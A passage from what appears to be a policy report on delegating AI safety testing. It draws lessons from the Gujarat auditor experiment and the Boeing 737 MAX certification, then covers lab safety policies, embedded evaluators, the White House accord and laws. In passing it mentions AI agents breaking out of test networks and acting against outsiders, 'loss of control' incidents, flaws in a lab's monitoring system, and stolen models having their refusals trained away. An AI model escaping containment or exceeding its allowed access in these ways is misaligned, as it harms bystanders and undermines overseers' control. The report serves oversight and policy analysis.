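| Many false alerts because military vehicles are rare | Indirectly, if the buyer gets the error rates |
| Mistakes caused by southern terrain and traffic | No |
| Crews firing too soon under southern rules | No |
| New errors after an update | No |

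The southern ally doesn't have to repeat the whole test. It can accept the northern results on crashes, ask for the full error counts and the exact software version, and test recognition again at home. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 2%, it would need to show the system about 150 civilian vehicles without a false alarm. The vehicles would have to be typical of what its crews will meet, so 150 pictures of the same few lorries wouldn't be enough. It would also have to rehearse with its own crews under its own rules. The northern ally could help by sharing its method and sending observers, as the NATO ranges do, but it can't test the system in conditions that don't occur on its own territory.

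### Where the nuclear comparison stops

Nine states own about 12,000 nuclear warheads between them, and each keeps its warheads under guard. A nuclear lock is inside the warhead, so a thief who steals the warhead takes the lock too. An AI model is a file, and a thief who copies it leaves behind the classifiers on the developer's servers and can train away many of the model's own refusals. Shared safeguards therefore protect less against theft than nuclear locks did, and the security of each site that holds a model matters more.

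Copying also has advantages. Engineers had to fit locks to weapons one at a time, whereas a company can quickly replace every copy of a model that it runs itself, though not the copies of an open model that other people have already downloaded.

Ownership also affects whether safety methods can be shared. American officials could decide to tell the Soviet Union about the locks because the laboratories that built them worked for the government. Companies build most of today's advanced AI, including much of what NATO uses, and may regard their safety methods as trade secrets. An ally that wants such a method may need consent from both a company and a government, and the September dispute suggests that either can refuse.

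Alignment methods often make a model more useful as well as safer, so deciding whether to share them with a rival is harder than it was with the early nuclear locks. A lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, though it might persuade a state to station its bombs in more places. Governments have had almost no chance to see how nuclear locks perform against a real thief, while people try to get past the safeguards of commercial AI models every day. If the companies shared what they saw, allies could learn from those attempts much faster than nuclear engineers could learn about their locks.

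## Audited industries: a field experiment and the Boeing 737 MAX

A pollution audit is much easier to check than a nuclear lock, because anyone with the right equipment can return to the factory and measure again. Researchers did this in Gujarat, India, in an experiment that changed the terms on which auditors worked. In a second well-documented case, American regulators relied on Boeing's own staff to certify the 737 MAX, and other countries relied on the American regulators.

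### How Gujarat's factories bought their audits

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied an environmental audit system that the High Court of Gujarat introduced in 1996. Every year, plants with high pollution potential had to submit an audit. The auditors visited three times, measured emissions, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for inaccurate reports.

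But the plant chose the auditor and paid the fee. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800), but plants reported paying 24,000 on average. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements. Plants could also shop around, so a reputation for leniency brought auditors business.

To check the reports, the researchers had independent engineers measure the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors working under the usual system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' particle readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. A plant that seems to comply narrowly attracts little attention from the regulator.

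### New terms for the same auditors

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. In 2009 and 2010, the researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, on new auditing terms and left the other 240 under the usual system. They assigned each of the 233 plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, giving the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

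The table shows the results for all pollutants near the end of the second year, calculated from the paper's regression estimates.

| Readings within the legal limit | According to auditors | According to repeat checks | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Usual system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New terms | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new terms therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new terms. Better auditors can't explain that difference, because the firms were the same, and dirtier plants can't either, because plants were assigned to the new terms at random.

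About six months after the last audits, the plants with new terms were also polluting less, with average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). The fall was clearest for water pollution. It came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases just above the limit. More honest reports therefore reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. The size of the average fall is less certain, because it shrinks by almost half if the highest 1% of readings are capped.

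This is stronger evidence than any available for AI testing, because Duflo and colleagues had a comparison group, an independent check on the auditors' reports and a direct measure of the harm. The difference in results came from the terms of delegation, since the auditors were often the same people doing the same job in both groups.

The experiment can't show which of the new terms mattered most. Reported pollution at the plants with new terms jumped when their auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped, but it started at all those plants at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the terms depend on each other. Without random assignment, for example, a plant could still shop for a lenient auditor even if somebody else paid the fee. They also warn that the effects could fade after two years if the engineers who repeat the readings start colluding with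 the auditors.

### What the American regulator handed to Boeing

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed less than five months later, killing 157. On both flights, flight-control software called MCAS had pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, which is part of the tail.

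The FAA then invited NASA and nine foreign authorities to examine the certification alongside FAA staff who had not worked on it. The resulting report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), describes how the FAA let Boeing's employees approve parts of the design on its behalf. At first, the FAA let them accept about 40% of the project's certification plans, and it delegated more as the work went on. It initially kept responsibility for the safety documents on MCAS, then delegated those too. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's certification organisation, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers.

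The FAA knew that MCAS existed but not how much it had changed. Boeing first intended the software for high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds because the aircraft behaved unacceptably near a stall. It didn't update the certification plans or some of the safety documents to describe the change. Its description of MCAS was also spread across several documents, and the FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, too late to influence the design. References to MCAS disappeared from the draft crew manual, so the FAA board that assesses pilots' training needs was not fully aware of the software. The review team believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

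Boeing's own staff were poorly placed to fill the gap. The reviewers found signs of undue pressure on the employees who acted for the FAA. Boeing's procedures also required these employees to try to settle a problem inside the certification organisation before involving FAA experts.

Investigators differed in how harshly they blamed the FAA. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by Democratic staff, called the agency's oversight "grossly insufficient" and attributed this to regulatory capture, meaning that the regulator had come to serve the company it regulated. According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), the committee also criticised production pressures and a "culture of concealment" at Boeing. The international reviewers, who had less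 reason to take sides in American politics, noted that most aviation authorities delegate to industry, and thought that even extensive delegation could be safe if the regulator stayed involved.

More staff and more candour might not have been enough, because Boeing and the FAA both assumed that a pilot would respond to a false activation of MCAS within four seconds. In that time, the software would move the stabiliser by only a little over one degree. The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault to expect. The reviewers found no studies to support it, and a NASA study had measured much slower reactions in airline pilots. A second check based on the same guidance would probably have missed the same error.

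### Why other countries relied on the certificate

According to Eurasia Review's *EU Watchdog Wants Own Safety Tests On Grounded Boeings*, aviation regulators normally accepted each other's assessments without investigating further. This saved much work, and the FAA seemed a safe partner. At the time of the international review, American airlines had recorded only one passenger death in more than ten years.

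For the MAX, however, a foreign regulator that relied on the FAA was also relying on Boeing, whose staff had approved much of the design. In the earlier formula, k (the share of missed flaws that the next check also misses) was close to 1. Dozens of countries could have recognised the certificate without anyone reviewing MCAS again.

After the second crash, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) changed course and grounded the MAX on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA did. In May, it said it would examine the entire flight-control system, including the displays, alerts and autopilot, according to Bloomberg's *EU pledges in-depth review of Boeing Max before approving return* (2019). City A.M.'s *Boeing 737 Max* lists four conditions that EASA had set by September for the aircraft's return: EASA would not delegate the decision to the FAA, the design had to undergo a broader independent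 review, investigators had to understand the crashes well enough, and crews had to be trained in the changes.

The independent work took a lot of labor. EASA (2020) said that about 20 of its experts had spent around 20 months on the MAX, or about 33 person-years if they all worked on it full-time. The agency cleared the aircraft after the United States, Brazil and Canada had done so. EASA's director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament at the time that the four conditions had been met, Airport Technology reported. No regulator could do this much work on every aircraft that a trusted partner certifies.

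EASA also delegates to manufacturers. In AIN's *Ky Warns Max Crisis Could Alter FAA-EASA Relationship* (2019), Ky admits that a staff of 800 can't dissect every software analysis by companies such as Airbus, but says that his agency must see and validate everything "safety-critical". That rule is sensible, but it depends on the regulator recognising what is critical. The FAA, too, had at first kept the MCAS documents rather than delegating them. The international reviewers noted that other authorities ask manufacturers to present anything novel as well as anything critical. Novelty is easier to spot, and MCAS would have qualified because it used the stabiliser in a new way.

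EASA could take the work back because it still had its own engineers and the legal power to keep the MAX out of European airspace. UK AISI has the technical staff but no comparable power over American models.

### A developer's staff and an ally's agency

The MAX case combined delegation to the developer with delegation to an ally, and the two had different weaknesses.

| | Boeing's staff acting for the FAA | The FAA acting for other countries |
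|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Their employer gained from quick approval | No sales at stake, but possible sympathy for a national manufacturer |
| Information | Direct access, with obstacles to passing it on | Dependent on what Boeing sent |
| Expertise | Detailed knowledge of the aircraft, with the designers' assumptions | Long experience, but too few specialists on the project |

An ally is therefore more independent than the developer's staff but may know much less. It can also lose its independence in practice if it mostly approves the developer's paperwork. Before relying on an ally's test of an AI model, a government should ask which results the ally produced itself and which it took from the developer. If CAISI, for example, had accepted a lab's own results on biological weapons, Britain would gain little by accepting CAISI's.

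### AI testers whom developers choose, pay or admit

A contractor such as Irregular most resembles a Gujarat auditor, because the lab chooses and pays it. That doesn't mean AI contractors falsify results as often. A plant in Gujarat bought its report for the regulator and had nothing to gain from bad news. A lab often wants to hear about flaws while it can still fix them, as OpenAI did when SecureBio found the missing refusals. A contractor is more tempted to shade a report when the lab mainly wants it to reassure customers or a government, so the same contractor could be much less trustworthy as a public auditor than as a private adviser.

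METR and UK AISI avoid part of the problem because developers don't pay them. But the plants in Gujarat also lost the power to choose their auditor, while AI developers can still favour a lenient tester or withdraw access from a strict one.

Labs could copy the Gujarat scheme by paying into a common fund, which an independent body would use to hire a tester for each major release. A different tester would then repeat some of the work. The hard part is keeping a lab from leaving when it is assigned a tester it dislikes. Gujarat's plants could not leave, because the regulator could close a plant that failed to submit an audit, but most testing of AI models is voluntary. The fund would also have to cover the full time a test needs. If it paid for only three days of a three-week test, independent testers would have the same reason to cut corners as Gujarat's auditors.

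Embedded evaluators could avoid the main weaknesses of both Boeing's staff and the FAA's engineers in the MAX case. Boeing's staff had the information but worked for the company, and the FAA's independent engineers didn't have that information. A METR evaluator inside a lab can have both independence and access, provided the lab's employees can speak to the evaluator without asking their managers first. METR's agreement with Anthropic allows employees to share confidential information, and a similar provision would have been useful at Boeing.

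Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results are more encouraging, because auditors used to a corrupt market became much more honest when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent about three days a year at each plant, and an evaluator who spends months in a lab may grow more attached to it.

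### How far AI differs

Pollution auditors compare a reading with a legal limit, such as 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre, but AI testers have few such limits. Without one, it is harder for a tester to say whether a model passed and for a government to know when to step in. A tester can still report measurements honestly. The new terms in Gujarat made both the reported amounts of pollution and the verdicts on compliance more accurate. An AI tester could likewise report how often a model broke into a network and let others decide what rate is acceptable.

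Aviation's detailed standards didn't prevent the 737 MAX crashes. Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had followed the rules. The international reviewers concluded that as systems become more complex, rules are less likely to cover every situation, so compliance doesn't guarantee safety. A fixed checklist for AI would probably go out of date faster than one for aircraft, and testers need time to look for dangers that aren't on it.

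AI models also change quickly, so an audit may describe a version that customers no longer use. Boeing's extension of MCAS caused a similar problem, though much more slowly. The remedy in both cases is to state exactly what was tested and repeat the relevant tests when a function changes. AI is easier to check than a factory in one respect, because a lab can store the exact version that a tester used and give it to someone else months later. The engineers in Gujarat usually arrived days after the auditor, when the plant's emissions might have changed.

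The shortage of qualified testers is harder to solve. In the first year of the experiment, 42 firms audited the plants, so under random assignment no plant could count on getting a friendly auditor. With only three or four organisations able to test a frontier model for biological dangers, a lab would soon know them all, and a tester checking another's work might go easy on it if the other would be checking its own work next. In Gujarat, the colleges that repeated the auditors' readings were not eligible to audit those plants. Government institutes could similarly recheck the work of private AI testers. Duflo and colleagues also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, which would suit audits of AI labs.

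Repeat checks can work without doubling the number of testers. If a tester invented ten results and each had an independent 20% chance of being rechecked, there would be an 89% chance that at least one was rechecked. Duflo and colleagues also mention a theoretical contract in which the principal secretly changes something and sees whether the agent reports it, which resembles planting flaws in a model.

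Better contract terms can't give auditors skills they lack, however. Gujarat's auditors already knew how to measure pollution, so they could improve as soon as they had a financial reason to be honest. An AI tester that doesn't know how to draw out a model's hidden abilities will miss them under any contract.

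## Laws, contracts and company policies: who remains responsible

A contract between a lab and a tester can settle who isolates the test network, who may publish the results and who pays for any damage, but it can't make the tester more skilled. It also binds only the parties that signed it. If a model breaks into a bystander's systems during a test, the bystander can still sue either the lab or the tester, even if the two have agreed which of them covers the cost.

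Company policies bind even less, because the company that wrote a policy can rewrite it. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July. Anthropic (2026) called the framework voluntary when it announced the first of these. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes such promises partly binding. A large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes and justify any important change within 30 days, though it can still weaken the framework.

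### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. This is an unusually far-reaching promise to rely on someone else. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. OpenAI said it was worried about a late race that left no time for adequate safety precautions.

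If OpenAI kept this promise, one fewer lab would be competing. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is safety-conscious enough, and a lab that considers itself the most careful can find a reason to keep competing. OpenAI was still competing with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI at the end of 2026. Keeping the promise could also reduce outside scrutiny, because OpenAI's researchers would be working for a project they might otherwise have checked independently.

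The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets the company's safeguards for dangerous capabilities, allows OpenAI to lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI argues that such a release raises the risk for everyone and limits what its own safeguards can achieve.

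That argument holds while the rival's safeguards are weak, but following it could lower standards permanently. Suppose three labs have equally capable models that each block 95% of misuse attempts, and then one lab lets its rate fall to 70%. The other two relax to 80%. They are still stricter than the first lab, and they add little risk because attackers already have an easier target. If a regulator then forces the first lab back to 95%, attackers will turn to the other two, where 20% of attempts succeed instead of the original 5%. The clause doesn't require OpenAI to tighten its safeguards again once the rival has improved.

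Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's old policy defined capability levels and the protections required at each, and that the company had committed to pause if it couldn't keep up with those requirements. The February 2026 version dropped this. Anthropic added an appendix of commitments related to competitors, and it now promises to hold back only if it has a significant lead over them.

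Anthropic defended narrowing its safety pledge with an argument about total risk. It said that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive also told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

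A pause by one careful lab could let a careless one take the lead. But a lab that promises to pause only when it is ahead is least likely to pause when the race is close, which is also when competitors in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model cut safety most. If two labs are level, neither has promised to stop, even if both would prefer to. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that Anthropic had presented its old promise as unconditional and could have said so if it had always meant to pause only alongside others.

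A conditional promise can be useful if it states what rivals would have to do. For example, "We will pause if you pause, and an outsider may check" gives each lab a reason to accept. OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses don't work this way. OpenAI may loosen its safeguards because of what a rival released, and Anthropic may keep going because of how fast a rival moves. Each company's standard therefore depends partly on the other's, and neither company is answerable for the combined result.

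### Evaluators inside the labs

After the summer's incidents, Amodei and Altman both pledged in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Altman spoke of "employee-like access". The two main arrangements so far differ considerably. The table's details on Anthropic come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Those on OpenAI come from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blog post that quotes Apollo Research's terms.

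| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October | 16 November |
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and records, for four agreed claims |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods |
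| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Power to stop a release | None announced | None announced |

Both evaluators can tell readers when redactions weaken a report, which is an improvement on a pilot that METR and Redwood Research ran at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. In CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood say that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and that they couldn't disclose the redactions. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

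Talking to staff is harder at OpenAI. Apollo can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored an alarm, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it from other evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal, which gives OpenAI some reason to be candid. But the engineer takes a risk with no assurance that the information will become public. At Boeing, such warnings also had to pass through the company first.

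Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack until the company fired him and two other safety employees. He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Under the published terms, assessors can ask to speak to further employees. Few employees need permission to talk to a colleague, so the terms support Korbak on the main point, although he has a dispute with his former employer.

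Both companies choose their evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. But Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this arrangement with an open letter from evaluators, who argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the lab. That demand seems reasonable, given how auditors in Gujarat behaved when the plants they audited paid them.

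OpenAI's other assessors are METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce and the AI research company Goodfire. METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Contract work can still make a model safer, but it gives the public weaker evidence.

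At Anthropic, METR has the widest access, while SecureBio can do only narrowly defined investigations and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic plans a middle tier of evaluators who would see more than SecureBio and could publish without approval. So "embedded evaluator" can mean an on-site investigator with broad access or a reviewer of one chapter of a report. By December, METR had been inside Anthropic for several weeks, and OpenAI's assessors had barely had time to begin. It's too early to say whether either programme has prevented anything.

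### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, calls for four layers of control at companies. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists these as safeguards on the models, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems. OpenAI presented its November agreements as support for this commitment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

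The accord sets weak requirements for outside auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it establishes no common auditor or single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and agree on standards themselves. A lab can therefore choose its auditor, define the auditor's job and help write the standard for judging it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads the terms as telling companies to press ahead and police themselves.

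The board committee may be the more useful part because it gives particular people the job of following up an auditor's findings, but nobody outside the company can force them to do it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", though Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* points out that it isn't legally enforceable. Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended the meeting but didn't sign.

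Ordinary law still applies to the companies that did sign. In November, California sued OpenAI over what its attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The accord is not a defense to the suit, though evidence of thorough outside checks might help OpenAI argue that it took reasonable care.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the strictest rules in force. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce the serious risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them with fines began a year later. A developer may hire outsiders to do the testing, but it remains responsible for the result.

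The Commission's AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access, and the Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. UK AISI and the embedded evaluators lack this power. A voluntary code of practice goes further on routine testing. Signatories agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators for their riskiest models, with some exceptions, but they choose the evaluators themselves.

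Europe's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. A manufacturer can't use a contract to escape liability to people injured by its defective products. A lab that hands its testing to a contractor therefore keeps that liability, however the two agree to share the cost.

American states have mostly required disclosure. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but not to hire any. Anthropic backed SB 53 and two other transparency bills, Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that such laws were no longer enough. He wants mandatory tests by qualified third parties for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated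 AI research. He also wants a government agency that can block or withdraw a dangerous model.

Two Californian proposals deal with the assessors. AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would let the public report auditors' misconduct, but it would not require anyone to commission an audit. The 2025 draft of SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given developers of certified models a defence against some claims for injury or property damage. Ordinary laws from California's 2026 session take effect in January 2027 at the earliest, so neither bill could bind anyone in December 2026.

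| Text | Status in December 2026 | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Developer's liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | The AI Office, for its own evaluations | Presumably the EU | Stays |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | The developer | Usually the developer | Stays |
| California SB 53 | In force | The developer, if it wants one | The developer, unless the assessor funds itself | Stays |
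| California AB 1405 (2025 draft) | Not in force | Whoever commissions the audit | Usually the same party | Stays |
| California SB 813 (2025 draft) | Not in force | The developer, from approved bodies | Probably the developer | Weaker for certified models |
| White House accord | Voluntary | The company | Left open | Stays |

SB 813 carries the greatest risk of moral hazard. A certificate would give a developer legal protection, and the developer could look for the approved body that granted one most easily, much as Gujarat's plants did. The state could reduce this risk by assigning certifiers or withdrawing approval from lax ones. Supporters could fairly answer that developers need some reward for volunteering, but a smaller reward, such as lower insurance premiums, would leave injured people's claims intact.

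A legal duty on one party can also make another party do less. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* describes a model in which one firm develops a general-purpose AI and another adapts it, for example to summarise doctors' notes. Each decides how much to invest in safety and performance. If the regulator sets a weak minimum (no higher than the firms would have reached anyway) for the second firm only, the developer may cut its own effort by more than the second firm adds, making the product less safe than it would be with no rule. Well-chosen minimums for both firms can make the product safer and sometimes leave both better off, because each knows the other must do its part.

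The model covers suppliers and their customers, but the same thing could happen between labs and testers. A law that made only the tester responsible for finding biological dangers would give the lab a reason to cut back its own checks. Requiring a minimum level of checking from both would be safer. The EU partly does this by keeping the developer's duty in place when the AI Office runs its own test.

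In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 experts, only 7.9% of them from industry, about 27 measures. Depending on the type of risk, 62% to 87% agreed that third-party audits before release would reduce it effectively, and 70% to 91% agreed that incident reporting and sharing security information would. The survey assumed that the law would require each measure and that competent regulators would oversee it, which was true of few audits in 2026.

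### What rivals can safely share

Laws and contracts work best between parties that answer to the same courts. Rival states have no shared court to enforce their agreements, so it matters more which work they share. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues weigh four risks of sharing safety research in each of four areas of work (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). Sharing may make AI more powerful everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm.

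| Area | More powerful AI everywhere | Help for the rival | Secrets | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification, such as confirming how much computing power a lab used | Mostly low | Mostly low | Details of chips and data centres | Hidden flaws that let a rival fake compliance |
| Protocols, such as common incident reports | Low | Low | Low if they avoid sensitive topics | States bending standards to suit themselves |
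| Infrastructure, such as shared computers | Possible, probably small | Possible, but easier to notice | Depends on the system | Misuse and tampering |
| Evaluations | Low | Methods for drawing out a model's abilities | High for cyber or weapons tests | Access to models and test systems |

They conclude that verification and protocols are the best areas for rivals to work on together. Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident, for example, mostly puts into writing what both sides already know. Evaluations are riskier because a method that is good at drawing out a dangerous ability may also improve the model. Asking models to "think step by step" raised their scores on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some products.

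Bucknall and colleagues assess only risks, not benefits, so sharing work in an area they consider safe may not bring much benefit. A shared definition of an incident wouldn't have sealed Irregular's network. Verification would be very useful if states agreed to slow down, but some of the tools barely exist. For instance, formal methods for proving that a system meets a specification can't yet handle language models. Someone could also tamper with jointly built verification tools, so the paper suggests developing them in the open and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw.

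Britain and the United States, as allies, already share evaluations, which require the most trust, and they gain more from this than they would from sharing protocols alone. Their main concern is protecting secrets, as sabotage by a British tester is hardly a realistic danger. An American agency may not want its choice of test to reveal a software flaw, and Washington's request in September suggests that it also worries about giving away its lead.

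Competing labs are somewhere in between. They share courts and often a government, so they can enforce a contract that penalizes theft, but each could profit directly from the other's techniques for getting the best out of a model. The exchange with Anthropic that OpenAI described in 2025 avoided most of this danger because each lab tested models that the other had already released. Testing before release would be more useful, but it would show a competitor what was coming. Labs can more safely give pre-release testing to a government institute or a nonprofit, and share protocols and warnings with each other.

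### Clauses that would make delegation safer

The failures of 2026 suggest six safeguards for any agreement that hands a model or a safety task to someone else. Most of them exist in part somewhere.

| Safeguard | Closest existing rule or practice |
|---|---|
| A named person responsible for containment | Anthropic's conditions for testers require containment checks |
| Security equal to the developer's | METR's team uses Anthropic's hardware and offices |
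| Prompt incident reports | Legal duties in the EU and California |
| Legal protection for testers | A promise in the EU code of practice |
| Guaranteed access | The AI Office's powers under the AI Act |
| A fallback if the partner withdraws | A partial rule in the EU code of practice |

To contain a model, one company must seal the network and the other must see proof of this before the model arrives. Giving both companies the same duty would repeat the mistake at Irregular, where each could assume that the other had checked. The contract could require the tester to try to reach the internet from every machine, and the developer to withhold the model's access key until it receives the result. The developer has good reason to insist on such a clause because the EU's security duty falls on it.

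Equal security would make more difference at a careless tester than at one like UK AISI. It's usually better, though, to let testers work on the developer's machines, which avoids an extra copy of the model and lets the developer watch them. During the pilot at OpenAI, staff accompanied the two evaluators on site, which may protect secrets but won't encourage an employee to speak up. For cases where a copy has to leave the building, Bucknall and colleagues propose research into how a third party could confirm, without seeing the model, that the copy's holder protects it properly.

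Existing reporting duties require developers to inform governments. The EU code gives signatories between two and 15 days, depending on the harm. SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A tester elsewhere running the same model may hear nothing in that time. Anthropic had identified its first three incidents by 24 July, and AISI's agents began to act against outsiders the next day, so even a two-day deadline would have been too long. Contracts should therefore require an immediate, confidential warning to everyone who holds the model, and a full explanation later.

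Testers also need legal protection because looking for flaws can break a developer's terms of use. Uuk and colleagues list access for vetted researchers with technical and legal "safe harbours", meaning a developer won't block or sue someone who tests in good faith. Signatories of the EU code promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who examine released models and follow basic rules. SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers at their own company, but generally not outside testers. Protection shouldn't cover carelessness towards third parties, or a contractor could leave a network open without being liable for the harm.

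Guaranteed access is rare outside the EU. The American executive order of June gives the National Security Agency a central role in early access to models, but within a "voluntary framework" (Breaking Defense, *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, 2026). Britain would need a guarantee from Washington rather than from a lab, and a later administration could withdraw it.

The fallback matters most when one check replaces another, and partners do withdraw. In August 2025, the same month that OpenAI and Anthropic published their tests of each other's models, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools over a possible breach of its terms, according to Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*. Anthropic said at the time that it would still allow access for safety tests, but that was its own choice. The EU code lets a developer go ahead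 without a qualified evaluator if it searched early and found none, provided it allows for the added uncertainty when it judges the risk. A stronger clause would name a second tester in advance and delay the release until one of the two had finished. UK AISI has no such clause to invoke, and Anthropic was free to release Claude Mythos 5.1 without UK AISI's test.
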